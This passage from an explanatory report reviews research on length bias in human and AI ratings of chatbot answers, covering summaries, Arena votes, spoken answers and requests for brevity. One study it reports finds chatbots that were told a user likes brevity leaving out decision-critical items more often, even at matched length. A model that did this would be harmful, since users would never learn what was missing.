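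Adding another fact raises the score on average if the fact's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. With $K$ at 40, the short answer scores 0.63, so a fact with a one-in-three chance of being supported is worth adding. Once the answer has $K$ supported facts, recall can't rise. The score then levels off if further facts are as accurate as those already in the answer, and falls if they are less accurate.

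Choosing $K$ is the hard part. *VERISCORE* sets it to the median number of facts in the tested models' answers to each type of question. If every model starts writing more, $K$ rises, and an answer that used to count as complete no longer does. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) avoids this by giving the model a list of claims to include and setting $K$ to the length of the list.

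The visa question also has a natural $K$ of six, the number of required documents. If each document counts as one fact, answer B scores 1, while A and the padded C both score 0.8. F1@K therefore accounts for the risk that longer answers contain more errors, but not for the time readers waste on padding.

### Summaries

The preference for length also weakened in early OpenAI data on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 7, then estimated how much each system's ratings rose per 100 extra characters. The rise averaged about 0.7 points for the six systems whose summaries averaged 127 to 175 characters, and about 0.3 points for the four whose summaries averaged 300 to 475. Different systems wrote the short and long summaries, so something other than length may explain part of the difference. Even the longest summaries were only about 80 words,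 so these data don't cover the length of a typical chatbot answer.

The researchers also checked whether the labellers had good reason to prefer longer text. Labellers rated the first three sentences of an article higher than the news site's reference summary (6.23 against 5.54), but the three sentences were about 50% longer. At equal length, the three sentences had an estimated rating of only 5.68, so length accounted for about 80% of their lead. The researchers then read the 20 cases in which the three sentences had won by at least three points. The reference summary left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10, so the researchers concluded that the labellers' judgements were reasonable. Adjusting for length alone would have removed most of this deserved lead.

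The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries of Reddit posts than people did. Adjusting for length lowered the models' win rate against the human summaries by about five percentage points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over a same-sized model trained only to imitate human summaries. All the summaries had to fit within 48 tokens, which left little room for padding.

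In another test, people preferred the shorter text. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other labellers compared each edited version with the original without knowing which was which.

| Type of edit | People preferred the edit | Reward model preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

People clearly recognized good cuts, though they chose them less often than good additions. The larger reward model chose the improved version about as often as people did when it was longer, but 10 points less often than people when it was shorter. Training a chatbot with that reward model would reward useful cuts too little.

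### Differences between requests

How much users value length depends on what they ask for. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft, analysed Arena votes from mid-2024 and from April to July 2025. The average answer grew from 563 tokens to 995 between the two periods. Caoui allowed the weight of length to vary with both the request and the user:

$$\beta_i(p) = \beta_0 + \beta_1^{\top} h(p) + \sigma \nu_i$$

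Here $\beta_0$ is the average weight, $h(p)$ summarizes request $p$ in three numbers, and $\nu_i$ is user $i$'s deviation, drawn from a bell curve. The spread of tastes across users is $\sigma$.

The average weight on length was 0.694 per standard deviation (roughly 1,200 tokens), which means that for a user with average tastes, that much extra text doubles an answer's odds of winning. The weight was positive for every type of request. Length improved an answer's chances most in writing, casual conversation, information seeking and practical guidance, and less in maths and coding, where users can more often check whether an answer works.

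These estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. When Caoui assumed a single weight on length for all users and requests, that weight was only 0.086. The formula also counts the thousandth token as much as the tenth, so it can't show whether the preference levels off. Caoui acknowledges that the weight probably partly reflects a preference for completeness.

For factual look-ups, the preference for longer answers is weaker but still positive. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Length had a weight of 0.334 across all requests and 0.156 for look-ups. If those weights are per standard deviation, as in Arena's usual method, they correspond to win rates of about 58% and 54% for the longer answer. Answers to look-ups averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis. A single weight can't show whether users would have preferred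 a 50-word answer to a 168-word one.

In these votes, users may have given longer answers some credit they didn't deserve. They rewarded citations unrelated to the claim almost as much as citations that supported it (weights of 0.27 and 0.29), so they seem to have responded to signs of thoroughness without checking them.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people preferred longer answers more strongly when the user's question was long or the topic was controversial. It used a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 chatbots on a scale from 1 to 100. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same question scored 5.56 points higher. The gain was 1.38 points larger for each standard deviation of extra length in the user's question, and 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics.

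A complicated question may reasonably need a longer answer, but the longer answer isn't necessarily better in the ways that matter most. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, answers to longer clinical cases failed on accuracy and harmlessness far more often than answers to shorter ones. Preference was negatively associated with safety for both longer and shorter cases.

### People who prefer short answers

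Some users may prefer shorter answers even when the average user prefers longer ones. In Caoui's main estimates, the weight users put on length averaged 0.694, with a standard deviation of 1.098. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 26% of users prefer the shorter answer when everything else is equal. The same calculation for Chen, Zheng and Zhu's data gives about 9%, from an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

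Levelling off would produce a difference like the one between 26% and 9%. The median answer in the 2023 dataset was only 57 words, so few people had reason to find it too long, while Arena's answers ran to hundreds of words. But the users and chatbots also differed between the two datasets. A bell curve also puts some people below zero even if no such people exist, and Caoui had little information about each person because the 2025 votes can be linked to a user only within a session, and there were about 1.2 votes per session.

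People's comments on the answers are more direct evidence. After their conversations, 24% of the participants in the 2023 dataset asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the automatic search for such comments found only about a fifth of them. The answers were short, so it isn't surprising that more people wanted extra detail.

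People who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight when rating other conversations. If that trend held, someone who asked for brevity every time would give length almost no weight, rather than strongly prefer shorter answers. This is an extrapolation, because almost nobody asked that consistently.

Expertise doesn't reliably reverse the preference for longer answers. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study usually chose the human answers, which tended to be shorter, but the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often switched to a weaker draft once it was longer. Neither study separated the effect of length from that of content.

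### Spoken answers

In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge length differently when they listen. Some people read GPT-4's answers to 80 questions, and others heard a synthetic voice speak the same text, so differences in content can't explain the results.

| Quality rated (0 to 2) | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
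| Suitable amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Easy to understand | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| Helpful | 1.95 | 1.95 |

In 90% of the cases where people marked an answer down for length, they thought it was too long. Yet they found the spoken answers just as helpful as the written ones. A rater may therefore think an answer is too long and still give it full marks for helpfulness, and a single overall score would not show that complaint.

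Cho and colleagues then collected 20,000 comparisons from people who heard the answers without reading them, and used these to train two small chatbots. With this training and instructions to keep answers compact and easy to follow, the chatbots' answers won or tied in about three quarters of comparisons with the original versions' answers. Simpler wording and the removal of bullet points may have helped as much as brevity.

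Other studies also find that people want less text when they have to listen:

- In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, nearly 65% of listeners thought the answers were too long. Among those who heard the longest explanations, 78% said they should be shorter.
- *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) describes an experiment by Trippas and colleagues in which people preferred longer search summaries when reading than when listening. Listeners preferred short summaries for questions with a single aspect, but had no clear preference for ambiguous questions.

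AI judges may miss this difference. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that models that judge spoken answers are significantly biased towards wordy ones.

### Text that people don't read

People may also stop reading before a long written answer ends. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked people's gaze and mouse movements as they judged answers. With long answers, their attention stayed mostly on the early part. They moved through short answers quickly and then went back over them. Stopping early could explain why the preference levels off, since people can't learn from text they don't read. Readers also may not penalize padding near the end of an answer if they never reach it.

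People's stated preferences about length may not match how they use the answers. In a small study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants said they valued longer, more comprehensive answers. But when one of the chatbots asked clarifying questions, only one of ten participants answered them directly.

Across 1,270 sessions with 29 users in *MemUse* (2026), longer replies went with higher satisfaction, but less so when a session had more continuity with earlier ones. A reply length one standard deviation above average went with satisfaction 0.18 standard deviations higher, and that difference shrank by 0.067 for each standard deviation of extra continuity. *MemUse* reports that long, generic replies backfire when users refer to earlier conversations. By these figures, though, longer replies went with lower satisfaction only when continuity was about 2.7 standard deviations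 above average, which would be rare.

Longer replies may help people less even when people like them. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined what students wrote after replies from an AI tutor. Students showed the least understanding, and most often became confused again, after the longest quarter of replies. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after adjusting for length. The study was observational, and the tutor may have written more to the students who were struggling most.

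### Requests for brevity

If a user asks for a short answer, the preference for length should reverse, but a short answer can still leave out something important. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what chatbots leave out when they are told that the user likes brevity. The researchers had marked some items in each scenario as critical to the user's decision and others as optional. The arrows show the change when the chatbot had this information about the user:

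| Model | Median length (words) | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |

The value of extra words levels off here. DeepSeek's short answers used less than a third as many words as its ordinary answers but kept 93% of their critical items. Most of the other 380 words covered optional items or none at all. All three models cut optional items more heavily than critical ones.

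Even so, Gemini's short answers left out 30% of the critical items, compared with 12% in its ordinary answers. A user who had asked for brevity might be pleased with such an answer and never learn what was missing. Most of the additional omissions were due to the shorter length. But among answers of the same length, Gemini was still 10 percentage points more likely to miss something critical if it had been told the user liked brevity.

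### What developers have chosen

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the company said that it was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave software developers a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels. The setting lets the same model serve people with different tastes, but it doesn't show which length is best for them.

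Voice products need a stricter standard for length. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, sets a standard of two to four sentences per reply, but agents should still give essential details, such as confirmation codes, however long they are. This separates needed content from padding, though it is a design rule and not a finding about what listeners prefer.

Users have only limited control over an answer's style, according to Caoui, because companies set much of it during training through their choice of examples, instructions to raters and reward models. In the Arena data, models from xAI and Google wrote the longest answers, and Anthropic's models consistently wrote shorter ones. Yet Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had similar estimated quality after Caoui adjusted for length and other features of style.
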